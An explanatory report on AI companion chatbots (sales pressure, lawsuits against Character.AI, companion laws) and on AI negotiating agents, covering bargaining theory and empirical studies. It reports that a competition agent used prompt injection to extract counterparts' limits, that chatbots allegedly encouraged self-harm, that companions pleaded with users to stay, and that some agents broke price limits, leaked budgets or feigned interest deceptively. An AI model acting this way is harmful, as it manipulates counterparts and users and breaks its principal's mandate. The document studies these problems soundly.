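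Other replies are harder to judge. The companion might point out that if it had a longer memory, the user would not have to explain a bereavement again. This is true and relevant, but it is also a very effective sales pitch. A rule against false statements would allow it, and a filter for emotional language might block a helpful answer.

Disclosure would not help much here. The user already knows that the maker earns money from its own premium plan, but may still trust the companion as they would a friend with nothing to gain. Disclosure would help more if the companion recommended another company's lamp and the maker secretly received a commission.

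The maker could let the companion answer questions about the plan but not bring up the subject itself. This would be better than a complete ban, which would keep the companion from answering even a simple question about the price. The user would buy the plan on an ordinary payment page outside the conversation, and the companion would have no tool for completing the sale. Cancelling should also happen outside the conversation, since a companion that can plead with a user who says goodbye could also plead with one who wants to cancel. The maker would probably lose some sales under these rules, so it has little reason to adopt them voluntarily.

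### The Character.AI cases

Some of the first lawsuits over companions concerned children. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had withdrawn from his family after becoming attached to the company's chatbots, and that the platform did not respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that other families then brought similar cases.

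In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others. The parties asked the court to pause her case while they completed the settlement (Los Angeles Times, *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens*, 2026). The terms were not immediately public. Because the parties settled, no jury decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

Character.AI announced in autumn 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. It still faced a lawsuit from Kentucky's attorney general, and a less redacted version of the complaint became public in October 2026. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the complaint describes conversations from 2025 in which chatbots allegedly encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. Oberoi could not reproduce this behaviour when he tested the service,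 but the company had added safety measures by then.

The company filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It planned to sell nearly everything it owned, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. Over 2.1 million of those accounts belong to minors, according to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*.

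Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale of this data. They warned that the proposed agreement did not require the buyer to keep Character.AI's privacy promises or honour users' requests to delete their chats. On 3 December they asked the court to delay the following week's hearing by seven days (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*). The court had not yet approved the company's two proposed sales, worth $44.7 million in total.

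The dispute shows that a companion can put its user at risk even if it never gives bad advice. A companion needs a record of what its user has confided, and if the company fails, it can sell that record.

### Rules in California and China

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. It excludes those used solely for purposes such as customer service or productivity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Because of the word "solely", an assistant that manages a user's email and also keeps them company would probably not be excluded.

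California's companion chatbot law requires operators to make clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Operators must also publish a safety protocol and, from 1 July 2027, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Users can sue, and Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) warns that damages could be steep.

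Telling users that a companion is AI does not necessarily remove its benefits. The people in De Freitas's 15-minute experiment who felt less lonely after talking to the AI had been told it was AI. Telling users may not prevent attachment either, since people can become attached to something they know is a chatbot.

China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government agencies had published them in April, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Article 13 requires companies to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them.

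Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* explains that Article 19 requires a convenient way to leave the service. De Freitas and colleagues found a similar problem, but their test companion already had a prominent button for ending the conversation, and people still stayed longer when it pleaded with them. Article 19's effect will therefore depend on whether regulators apply it to the companion's replies as well as to the button.

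## What a negotiating agent has to do

Unlike a companion, a negotiating agent deals with a counterpart as well as its user. The counterpart may want a deal just as much as the user does, but gains from terms that are worse for the user. Economists have studied this situation for decades, and their concepts help define what the agent should aim for and which mistakes its software should prevent.

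### Limits and surplus

A seller's *alternative to a deal* is whatever they would do if the negotiation failed. Suppose the user is selling a bicycle and a repair shop has offered $50 for it. The user has no reason to take less from anyone else, so $50 is their *reservation price*, the worst price they would still accept. If the buyer could get a similar bicycle elsewhere for $70, the buyer's reservation price is $70. The prices between the two limits form the *bargaining zone*, and the $20 difference is the *surplus*. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 50 and the buyer gains 70 − *p*, which always add up to $20.

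If the seller gets a better alternative, such as a $62 offer from a second buyer, that offer becomes the seller's reservation price with the first buyer. Splitting the remaining gain evenly would then raise the price from $60 to $66. An agent may therefore do more for its user by finding another buyer than by arguing with the first one.

If the buyer would pay at most $45, there is no bargaining zone and the agent should walk away. A high rate of completed deals is therefore not enough to show that an agent negotiates well.

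### Trading one issue for another

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) distinguished the "distributional" side of bargaining, where more for one party means less for the other, from the "efficiency" side, where the parties look for changes that benefit both. Haggling over price alone is distributional, but negotiating a second issue as well can make both sides better off.

Suppose the seller values the time it would take to deliver the bicycle at $5, and the buyer, who has no car, would pay $15 extra for delivery. With delivery, the seller's minimum price rises to $55 and the buyer's maximum to $85.

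| Deal | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60, buyer collects | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| $60, seller delivers | $5 | $25 | $30 |
| $70, seller delivers | $15 | $15 | $30 |

Any price between $65 and $75 with delivery is better for both sides than $60 with collection. To find such a deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about. But if the seller's agent reveals that delivery costs only $5, the buyer can push for a price near $65. The agent also can't agree to such a deal on its own, because the user wants to approve any promise of delivery.

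### Rubinstein's alternating offers

Both sides prefer any price inside the bargaining zone to no deal, so their limits alone do not determine the price. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) shows how what each side loses by waiting can determine it. In its model, one side proposes a division of the surplus, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They continue until they agree.

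A *discount factor* measures each side's patience. If the seller's is 0.9, a gain of $10 in the next round is worth $9 to them now. Call the first proposer's discount factor *d*₁ and the other side's *d*₂. Let *x* be the share the first proposer gets when proposing, and *y* the share the other side gets when it proposes. Each proposer offers just enough to make waiting pointless:

- 1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*
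- 1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*

Solving for *x* gives the first proposer's share, *x* = (1 − *d*₂)/(1 − *d*₁*d*₂). For the bicycle, the price is $50 plus the seller's share of $20.

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | First proposer | Seller's share | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Seller | 71% | $64.29 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | Buyer | 64% | $62.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Seller | 53% | $60.53 |
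| 0.9 | 0.9 | Buyer | 47% | $59.47 |

In the first row, the buyer gains $5.71 by accepting. By refusing, the buyer could get the bicycle for $62.86 in the next round and gain $7.14, but at a discount factor of 0.8 that is also worth $5.71 now, so the buyer accepts at once. The more patient side gets more, and proposing first gives a small advantage.

### What patience means for software

An agent does not get tired or need the money, and it can exchange several offers in a minute, so it might seem to have a discount factor of 1. If both sides had a discount factor of 1, Rubinstein's formula would give 0/0 and would not predict how they split the money.

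Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, distinguish two kinds of patience. *Economic patience* reflects what the user actually loses from delay, while *strategic patience* is the discount factor the agent is prompted to apply in each round. The user or deployer can set strategic patience freely, and it need not match economic patience. In their experiments, the best setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

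A prompt can also set an agent's patience in words instead of a number. In *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024) told some agents to be patient and others that they were busy and wanted to close quickly. They then used Rubinstein's formula to estimate discount factors from the resulting prices, and got about 0.59 for the patient agents and 0.28 for the busy ones.

Delay can reduce the expected value of a deal even if nobody minds waiting, because the deal may fall through. If there is a 10% chance each day that it does, a gain tomorrow is worth at most 90% as much as the same gain today. At the same rate, the discount factor for a one-minute round is about 0.99993.

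Fast rounds remove most of the advantage of proposing first, but the more patient agent still gets the larger share. If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 apply to a whole day and the agents exchange offers every few seconds, the seller's share approaches ln 0.8/(ln 0.9 + ln 0.8), or about 68%. The price is then about $63.59, whichever agent proposes first.

Rubinstein also considered bargainers who lose a fixed amount with each round. If the first proposer loses even slightly less per round than the other side, the first proposer gets the whole surplus. In this model, an agent that loses nothing per round could make the first offer to a busy person and sell them the bicycle for $70. A real buyer would probably stop replying, but the result shows why a person bargaining against software might be at a disadvantage.

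An agent can also be too patient for its user. A seller whose rent is due on Friday may be better off with $60 on Thursday than a slightly higher price on Sunday. The agent will not take this into account unless someone gives it the deadline or a suitable rule.

### When neither side knows the other's limit

Rubinstein's bargainers agree immediately because each knows what the other would accept. In an ordinary sale, the $50 and the $70 are *private information*. A seller who asks for more earns more if the buyer accepts, but the buyer is more likely to leave. A buyer who offers less faces the same tradeoff. Both sides therefore have a reason to exaggerate, and some worthwhile deals fail.

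Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers one seller, one buyer and one object. Each side knows its own value for the object but only the range and likelihood of the other's, and the two ranges overlap. In that case, no procedure can do all of the following:

- transfer the object whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and never otherwise
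- give both sides a reason to be honest about their values
- leave each side expecting to do at least as well as it would by not taking part
- work without money from an outsider.

For example, suppose each side's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite discuss, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 25, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 25/3. Our seller, whose value is $50, asks for $58.33, and the buyer, whose value is $70, offers $55. They don't trade, although both would have gained at $57.

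In this example, no other rules would produce a larger total gain on average. The parties trade only if their values differ by at least $25, so about 44% of worthwhile deals fail. These are the deals with the least to gain, so the parties lose only about 16% of the possible total gain. To make every worthwhile deal happen, an outsider would have to contribute at least $16.67 per negotiation, which equals the average possible gain from trade.

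The theorem depends on uncertainty about whether any deal is worthwhile, as Figueroa (2026) notes in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. If everyone knew that the seller's limit was below $50 and the buyer's was above $60, a fixed price of $55 would always work.

Honest agents would not solve the problem either. Suppose two assistants truthfully exchanged their users' limits and split the difference. A seller who knew this could raise the price from $60 to $65 by giving their assistant a limit of $60 instead of $50. The buyer could similarly understate the most they would pay. If both exaggerated enough, the assistants would find no bargaining zone. The theorem assumes that people calculate in this way. Those who exaggerate less can complete more deals, but they risk getting a smaller share of the surplus.

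### Fixed instructions as an advantage

An agent with less freedom can sometimes get a better price. Schelling imagined a house that is worth $20,000 to its buyer. The buyer sends an agent who can pay at most $16,000, a limit set by a board of directors that cannot meet again for months. If the seller knows this and would still gain by selling at $16,000, their best choice is to accept. The agent would have a weaker position if they could telephone the board.

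The agent's instructions have to be hard to change, and the other side has to know this. Otherwise the seller gives up flexibility for nothing. Most software agents would struggle to meet these conditions, because the buyer can't inspect the seller's system prompt and the seller can usually change it in seconds. If the agent writes that it has no authority to go below $65, the buyer has little reason to believe it. A classifieds site could make the claim credible by publishing the seller's minimum and locking it for a week.

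The approval step that protects users also weakens this kind of commitment. If the buyer knows the agent can ask its user about a lower offer, the buyer can insist that it ask. But a rigid agent may lose the sale. If the seller's agent cannot go below $65 and the buyer's cannot go above $55, they will not make a deal, even though both users would accept $60. The seller could also misjudge the buyer and commit to $75, which this buyer would never pay.

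A negotiator can also be partly committed to a demand. In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta models bargainers who can back down from their demands but are penalized if they do. Damage to their reputation can be such a penalty. Schelling observed that a party with many other negotiations can credibly refuse a concession by pointing out that everyone else would then ask for it. A company that runs the same selling agent for thousands of people could make this argument more convincingly than one person selling a bicycle.

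Human delegates also need a reason to work hard. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* (Cai and Cont, 2000) studies how a seller can write a contract that motivates an intermediary and gives the seller an advantage over the buyer. Software does not need a commission to keep bargaining, but its user still has to make sure it pursues the right goal.

### Early negotiating systems

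Kasbah's agents could follow a price curve but could not hold a conversation. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Facebook researchers Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to both bargain and converse. They collected 5,808 conversations in which two people divided a set of books, hats and balls. Each person had different private values for the items, so both could often gain by trading one kind for another.

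A model that only imitated these conversations was too willing to compromise. The researchers then had it practise against a copy of itself. They kept the copy fixed because training both sides at once made their language drift away from English. They also had the model plan ahead by generating ten possible messages before each turn, simulating five continuations for each, and choosing the message with the best average result. Some of the trained models pretended to want a worthless item so that they could later give it up as a concession.

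The strongest version bargained harder but reached fewer agreements. When it made a deal with a person, it scored 8.0 out of 10 and the person scored 7.1. It reached agreement in 57% of conversations, compared with 77% for the model that imitated people. With failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.6, slightly below the imitating model's 4.7.

He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, moved to real advertisements from the classifieds site Craigslist, including ones for bicycles. Earlier systems that learned strategy and language together could become ungrammatical or repetitive when training rewarded them for better deals. He and colleagues divided the work among three components:

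1. A *parser* turns the other side's message into a simple code, such as `propose(price=150)`.
2. A *manager* chooses the next move, such as `counter(price=245)`.
3. A *generator* finds suitable wording for that move.

The developers could then change the strategy without changing the language. They could train the manager to get the best price or an equal outcome, or have it follow a rule such as splitting the difference.

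Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, used a similar division to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances but cannot enforce promises. A planning program chose the moves, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Current language models can handle a whole negotiation from a short prompt, but separating the decision from the wording still gives the deployer more control.

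### Finding out what the user wants

An agent can negotiate only as well as it knows the user's preferences. Many people would answer "What is your minimum?" with the price they hope to get. An agent selling a user's bicycle should instead ask what the user will do if nobody buys it. If the user would sell it to a repair shop for $50, the agent should not accept less than that from a buyer.

An assistant can learn how much the user values other issues by asking them to compare offers. It could ask whether the user would rather get $60 and have the buyer collect the bicycle, or get $65 and deliver it. If the user has no preference, avoiding delivery is worth about $5 to them. Users can usually answer a few questions like this more easily than they can put a price on an hour of their time.

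The answers then go into the mandate. Some belong in the model's prompt, while others are safer in code that the model cannot read.

| Part of the mandate | The bicycle sale | Where to put it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking price | $80 | Prompt and code |
| Minimum price | $50, or $55 with delivery | Code only |
| Delivery | Only with the user's approval | Prompt and code |
| Deadline | Thursday evening | Code only |
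| What buyers may learn | Age, condition and viewing times | Prompt |
| When to ask the user | Swaps and other unusual offers | Prompt |

Commercial systems take a similar approach. According to Liang and Xu, negotiating agents from companies such as Pactum and Arkestro receive contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules, but no discount factor.

### Keeping the limit secret

An agent that knows its limit can plan around it, but can also reveal it. Deng and colleagues gave each agent its limit and had it write its strategy in parentheses before each message. The software deleted the strategy before forwarding the message, which had to be an offer, an acceptance, a rejection, a counteroffer or an end to the conversation. This restriction made it less likely that an agent would reveal its limit by accident. In early trials, agents sometimes treated the limit as a target and went slightly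 past it, so the researchers repeatedly instructed them that the limit was absolute. Even then, agents occasionally broke it.

Keeping the seller's price limit out of the prompt prevents the model from stating it, but a buyer can still infer it from the offers. If the asking price falls by $5 a day, a buyer who guesses the deadline can work out the final price and wait for it.

A fixed minimum in the code has a similar weakness. If the agent tries to accept every offer and the code rejects those below $50, a buyer could start at $40 and add a dollar at a time until the sale went through at $50. The deployer can avoid this by adding a second, higher threshold that changes during the negotiation. The agent might accept nothing below $65 at first, then lower the threshold if no other buyer appears.

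### Choosing the offer and writing the message

In a current assistant, ordinary code could choose the next price and the language model could write the message. If the code chooses $66 on the condition that the buyer collects the item, the model might write, "I could do $66 if you can pick it up this week." The software can then check that the message contains no other price before sending it.

The code for each move has to include everything the parties are negotiating. In one conversation that He and colleagues collected, the buyer of a television offers $225 if the seller will deliver it, but the parser records only `counter(225)`. The seller agrees, and the final offer again contains only the price. A program that relies on the code will lose the promise of delivery, even though people can remember it. Each offer for the bicycle therefore needs a field for delivery as well as price.

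Even after code has chosen the terms, the model's wording can create problems. The model might describe worn brakes as "like new" or falsely claim that another buyer is on the way. A check on prices would not catch either statement, and whether an agent may bluff is a separate legal and ethical question.

### Checking an offer before accepting it

The software should check the actual terms of a deal, not the model's description of them. A basic check for the bicycle could look like this:

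```python
def may_accept(offer, now):
    minimum = 55 if offer.delivery else 50
    return (offer.currency == "USD"
            and offer.total >= minimum
            and now < offer.expires
            and (offer.user_approved or not offer.delivery))
```

Each field in the contract needs a precise meaning. In four of Liang and Xu's negotiations, a model entered the price per unit instead of the total payment.

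This check identifies the offers the agent must refuse. To decide whether to accept any other offer, the agent has to compare it with what it could expect by continuing to negotiate. Suppose the agent is a seller with a minimum price of $50 and a discount factor of 0.9, and it expects to get $64.29 in the next round. That future gain of $14.29 is worth 0.9 × $14.29 = $12.86 now, so the agent should accept an offer of $62.86. In practice the agent has to estimate the future price, and it may be wrong.

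Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models, which sometimes accept deals that lose money. They also suggest limits on the number of rounds, rules for passing stalled negotiations to a person, and final-offer procedures for urgent deals. For the bicycle, the agent could make a final offer on Thursday afternoon and ask the user what to do if the buyer refuses.

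## How well language models negotiate

Checks in code can stop an agent from accepting a bad offer, but they cannot make it bargain well. Within the limits those checks set, the user's gain depends on the model, its instructions and the counterpart. Researchers have mostly measured this gain by having agents negotiate with each other, because software can run thousands of negotiations quickly and cheaply.

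### A market for colleagues' belongings

In Project Deal, Anthropic's experiment with 69 of its employees, people exchanged real goods on the terms their agents had agreed. Each person had a budget of $100. Afterwards, the company gave them a gift card for that amount, plus what their agent had earned and minus what it had spent. The agents traded on Slack, a workplace chat service. Software gave them turns in random order to post an item, make an offer or close a deal, and they bargained in ordinary sentences with no set format.

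In the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was close to 4. Forty-six percent said they would pay for such a service. The interviews had taken less than ten minutes, so the agents knew little about their users, and one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

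Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants did not know that the models differed, and they learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four.

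The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the choice of model made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
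| Price when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A stronger agent improved the price by 12–13%, on an average price of about $20. The gap was much wider for a broken folding bicycle, which Opus sold for $65 and Haiku, in another run, sold to the same buyer for $38.

The price estimates compare the same items across runs, but they can include only items that sold. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus agents may have found better opportunities, in which case the figures overstate the model's effect on price.

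The price advantages also nearly cancel out when both sides use Opus. The seller's agent adds $2.68 and the buyer's agent takes off $2.45, so the price is only $0.23 higher than between two Haiku agents. Upgrading one agent therefore mostly moves money to its user from the other party. People did not appear to trade more when everyone had the strongest model. The real market, in which every agent used Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three runs averaged 199.

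### Disadvantages that users did not notice

The people with weaker agents did not seem to realise that they had done worse. Average fairness ratings were 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus run higher and 11 ranked their Haiku run higher, a split that could easily arise by chance.

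This is weaker evidence than it may appear. With only 28 people, the true share who would prefer the Opus result could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%. The rankings also covered everything a person had bought and sold, so someone might reasonably have preferred a run in which they paid a little more for things they liked.

A disadvantage would be even harder to notice outside an experiment, because an ordinary seller sees only one set of results, while these participants could compare four. Someone who gets $38 for a broken bicycle does not find out that another agent would have sold it for $65.

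The participants were volunteers from the company that makes the models, and they traded with colleagues using money the company had given them, so they had little reason to exploit each other's agents. In a market of strangers and businesses, traders would have more reason to do so, and the gap between strong and weak agents could be larger.

### Efficient deals and loss-making ones

Project Deal can't show how close the agents came to the best possible result, because nobody knew exactly what each item was worth to each person. Liang and Xu instead used an invented problem with a known solution. A manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit, and a shop sells it for $60. The two negotiate how many units the shop will order and how much it will pay in total. The shop knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40), while the manufacturer knows only that both are equally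 likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and neither earns anything without an agreement.

The full study had 9,840 negotiations. In the core set of 2,160, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained with a copy of itself under 16 conditions, 15 times per condition. The conditions varied the level of demand, which side made the first offer, and how patient each side was prompted to be. Liang and Xu compared the results with what perfectly rational bargainers would do.

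| Bargainers | Agreements | Average rounds | Share of the possible surplus | Loss-making contracts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier models (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |
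| Rational bargainers, in theory | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | None |

Across all nine models, the agents agreed in 98.9% of negotiations. This rate is less impressive because neither side had an alternative to the deal, so any profitable contract was better than none. The experiment did not test whether an agent walks away when its user has a better offer elsewhere.

The agents were also slow to reach deals, taking 2.98 rounds on average. When Liang and Xu reduced the value of later deals according to the discount factors in the prompts, the agents kept only 66% of the possible surplus, compared with 96% for rational bargainers. But some of the discounts were very steep, with the most impatient bargainers losing 60% of a deal's value each round. Since a round between agents takes only seconds, Liang and Xu treat the result as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

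More worryingly, baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in almost a fifth of cases, even though the prompts included the profit formulas and told the agents to reject any offer that would lose them money. For example, if the manufacturer agrees to supply 50 units for $1,400, it loses $100 because the units cost $1,500 to make.

Performance varied widely among the baseline models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can reason through a problem before answering, captured 98.7% of the possible surplus, while GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason this way, captured 84.6%. Liang and Xu also link reasoning ability to avoiding losses. A deployer who chooses an old model to save money could therefore lose far more on a single contract than the better model would have cost.

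Even the strongest models had an easier task than most real negotiators. Their prompts gave them the costs, the resale price, the probabilities and the other side's patience. An agent selling a bicycle would have to find out or guess most of this.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports other costly failures in a simulated consumer market where agents acted for both buyers and sellers. Some buyers' agents exceeded their budgets, and some revealed the budget to the seller. Other negotiations deadlocked.

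Rejecting any price above the user's budget would stop the overspending. But if the seller learns the budget, the seller can insist on the full amount, and the check will approve it. Limiting the number of rounds would end a deadlock, but the user would still go without a deal that both sides might have wanted.

### Does a more capable model get a better deal?

Project Deal supports the claim that more capable models negotiate better, at least among Claude models. Anthropic notes that Zhu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about model size and negotiating ability.

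Liang and Xu found the same pattern within OpenAI's models. The buyer got 37.9% of the surplus when GPT-5.2 bargained with itself, and 35.2% when the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced it as the buyer. Swapping the two models' roles raised the buyer's share by about 17 percentage points, which implies that GPT-5.2 got roughly 52% when it bought from GPT-5-mini. The weaker model therefore reduced its user's share by about 3 points as a buyer but about 14 as a seller.

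The advantage was not reliable when the two sides used models from different providers. Among the strongest models, Gemini 3 Pro got 67% of the surplus when buying from other companies' models and 48% when selling to them. Qwen3-Max was good at finding valuable contracts, capturing 98.7% of the possible surplus when bargaining with itself, but it got only 27% when selling to other companies' models.

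When the models bargained with themselves, the buyer got on average 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Neither side had a more capable model, so the differences must come from how each model behaves as buyer and seller. Liang and Xu used the same basic prompts for all the models and warn that the shares could change under other instructions.

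These results don't contradict Project Deal, which tested only Claude models, while Liang and Xu tested none. A provider may train all its models in similar ways, so its stronger models may differ from its weaker ones mainly in how well they reason. Models from different providers can also differ in how readily they concede.

*LLM Rationalis?* is harder to reconcile with Project Deal. It compared human negotiators with four leading models, in ordinary language and with only numerical offers, and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to start at the extremes of the bargaining zone and aim for fixed points, regardless of their leverage. People adapted more smoothly to the situation and worked out the other side's position. A model that ignores its leverage may do well in a simple sale but badly when the user has a strong alternative it should exploit.

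A useful ranking of negotiating agents has to account for their roles, since an agent may look skilled because it had the easier side. *PieArena*, a benchmark based on negotiation exercises from business-school courses, corrects for this. It pairs each model with itself, with other models and with people.

For most users, a stronger model from the same provider is probably safer, mainly because it makes fewer serious mistakes. It won't necessarily get a larger share of the surplus when the other side uses another company's model. Anyone building an assistant to sell used goods should test it as a seller against buyers' agents from several providers.

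### Warm and dominant agents

The experiments above were mainly about the models. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) gave every participant's agent the same model and held a competition to write the best prompt. The July 2025 version covers 180,098 negotiations and 278 participants from more than 40 countries. According to Liang and Xu, the 2026 version covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

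In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated an employment contract, a rental contract and the price of a chair in separate exercises. Each contract covered several issues, so agents could also gain by conceding on one issue in return for another. Every agent met every other agent in both roles, so each agent had 392 negotiations per exercise in the final.

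A separate model, GPT-4.5, then scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm prompts instructed the agent to be friendly and understand the other side's needs, while dominant prompts instructed it to be firm and press its own interests. A prompt could score highly on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and the two sets of ratings agreed well.

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more agreements, though they accepted slightly worse prices. The average agreement rate ranged from 63% for the rental contract to 75% for the table. In the table negotiations, each extra 10 points of warmth was associated with about $1.20 more for the agent when failed negotiations were counted as zero, but about $1.20 less among completed deals.

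Dominance had a clearer benefit in the chair negotiations. An extra 10 points of dominance was associated with a gain of about $0.60 across all negotiations and $0.80 among completed deals. Dominance had no significant effect on the price of the table. In the two contract exercises, dominant agents created slightly less total value when they reached a deal.

These results depend on how much the agent's side loses when a negotiation fails. In the competition, an agent that failed to reach a deal earned nothing. A user who has another buyer waiting with a similar offer loses very little if a negotiation fails, so warmth would help less and firmness might help more.

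Warmth and dominance also had small effects, together explaining about 0.2% of the variation in how much an agent earned in the table negotiations. The researchers did not assign these qualities at random, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have given their agents better advice on other matters.

The 157 competitors who entered both rounds moved in the opposite direction. After receiving feedback on the first round, they wrote prompts that were less warm and more dominant on average. They may have paid more attention to the prices in completed deals than to the sales they had lost.

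MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the agents. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to earn much. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport like a therapist, then use what it learned to get every bit of value from the deal. It did well at both reaching agreements and earning value.

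The overall winner, NegoMate, followed a prompt to work out its objectives, the importance of each issue and when to walk away before making an offer. Vaccaro's team describe a similar prompt that also told the agent to hide its reasoning from the other side. It earned the most points in the contract exercises and ranked in the 99th percentile for total value created. Newer models often reason before answering even without such a prompt, so the advantage may be smaller today.

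Another successful agent, Inject+Voss, used prompt injection to get other agents to reveal the offers they were willing to make. It ranked among the best at claiming value but in the bottom 12% for its counterparts' satisfaction, which also counted in the competition.

To check those satisfaction scores, which came from models, the researchers had a model predict the ratings that people had given after earlier negotiations. Across 228 ratings, the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.58, so the predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in people's ratings. A company that wants to keep its suppliers happy would therefore need other evidence besides these scores.

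### Do the user's instructions matter?

Project Deal seems to show that instructions about how to negotiate matter little. Some participants asked their agents to be pleasant to colleagues, while others wanted them to start with very low offers and bargain hard. Anthropic had Claude identify the aggressive instructions from interviews with the participants. These instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, on its price once the asking price was taken into account, or on what buyers paid.

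The agents did respond to their instructions. One participant, Rowan, asked his agent to adopt the style of a down-on-his-luck cowboy, and it stayed in character while selling a toy dog and bargaining for a bicycle.

The data are too uncertain to support Anthropic's conclusion that "model quality mattered much more" than aggressive prompting. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated $0.56 more per item, with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a plausible range from about $3 less to about $4 more. An aggressive prompt could therefore have saved a buyer more than the $2.45 that Opus saved without the experiment detecting it.

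Other research has found that instructions and the people who write them do matter. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) tested the same model with prompts written by different people. Liang and Xu report that the agents' results reflected and even amplified differences between these people. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is somewhat at odds with this work, which linked agents' performance to people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies.

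Results in the competition also differed greatly between prompts. Agents' average earnings in the table negotiations ranged from $3.46 to $61.29, although most were much closer to the overall average of $37. Since all the agents used the same model and faced the same opponents, the prompts must account for nearly all of this gap.

Several differences in design could explain why Project Deal found so little:

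- *How much of the behaviour came from the prompt.* The competition's organisers told each agent to pretend that it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the participant's advice. In pilot tests, this made agents follow the prompts more closely. Project Deal's agents had no such instruction reported, so a few words about tone had to compete with the model's usual habits.
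- *How much work went into the prompt.* Competitors could test their prompts against other agents and revise them, and finalists had five days to do so. Project Deal's participants answered questions for less than ten minutes and could not intervene afterwards.
- *How many negotiations each person had.* In the real market, each participant took part in an average of 5.4 deals. An agent in the competition's final had almost 1,200 negotiations, enough to reveal small differences.
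- *Which instructions the researchers compared.* Project Deal's test covered only aggression, while competitors could also change how their agents prepared, made offers and decided when to leave.

The results on tone may not conflict. In the competition, warmth and dominance changed earnings by about a dollar for each 10 points, and Project Deal was too small to detect an effect of that size.

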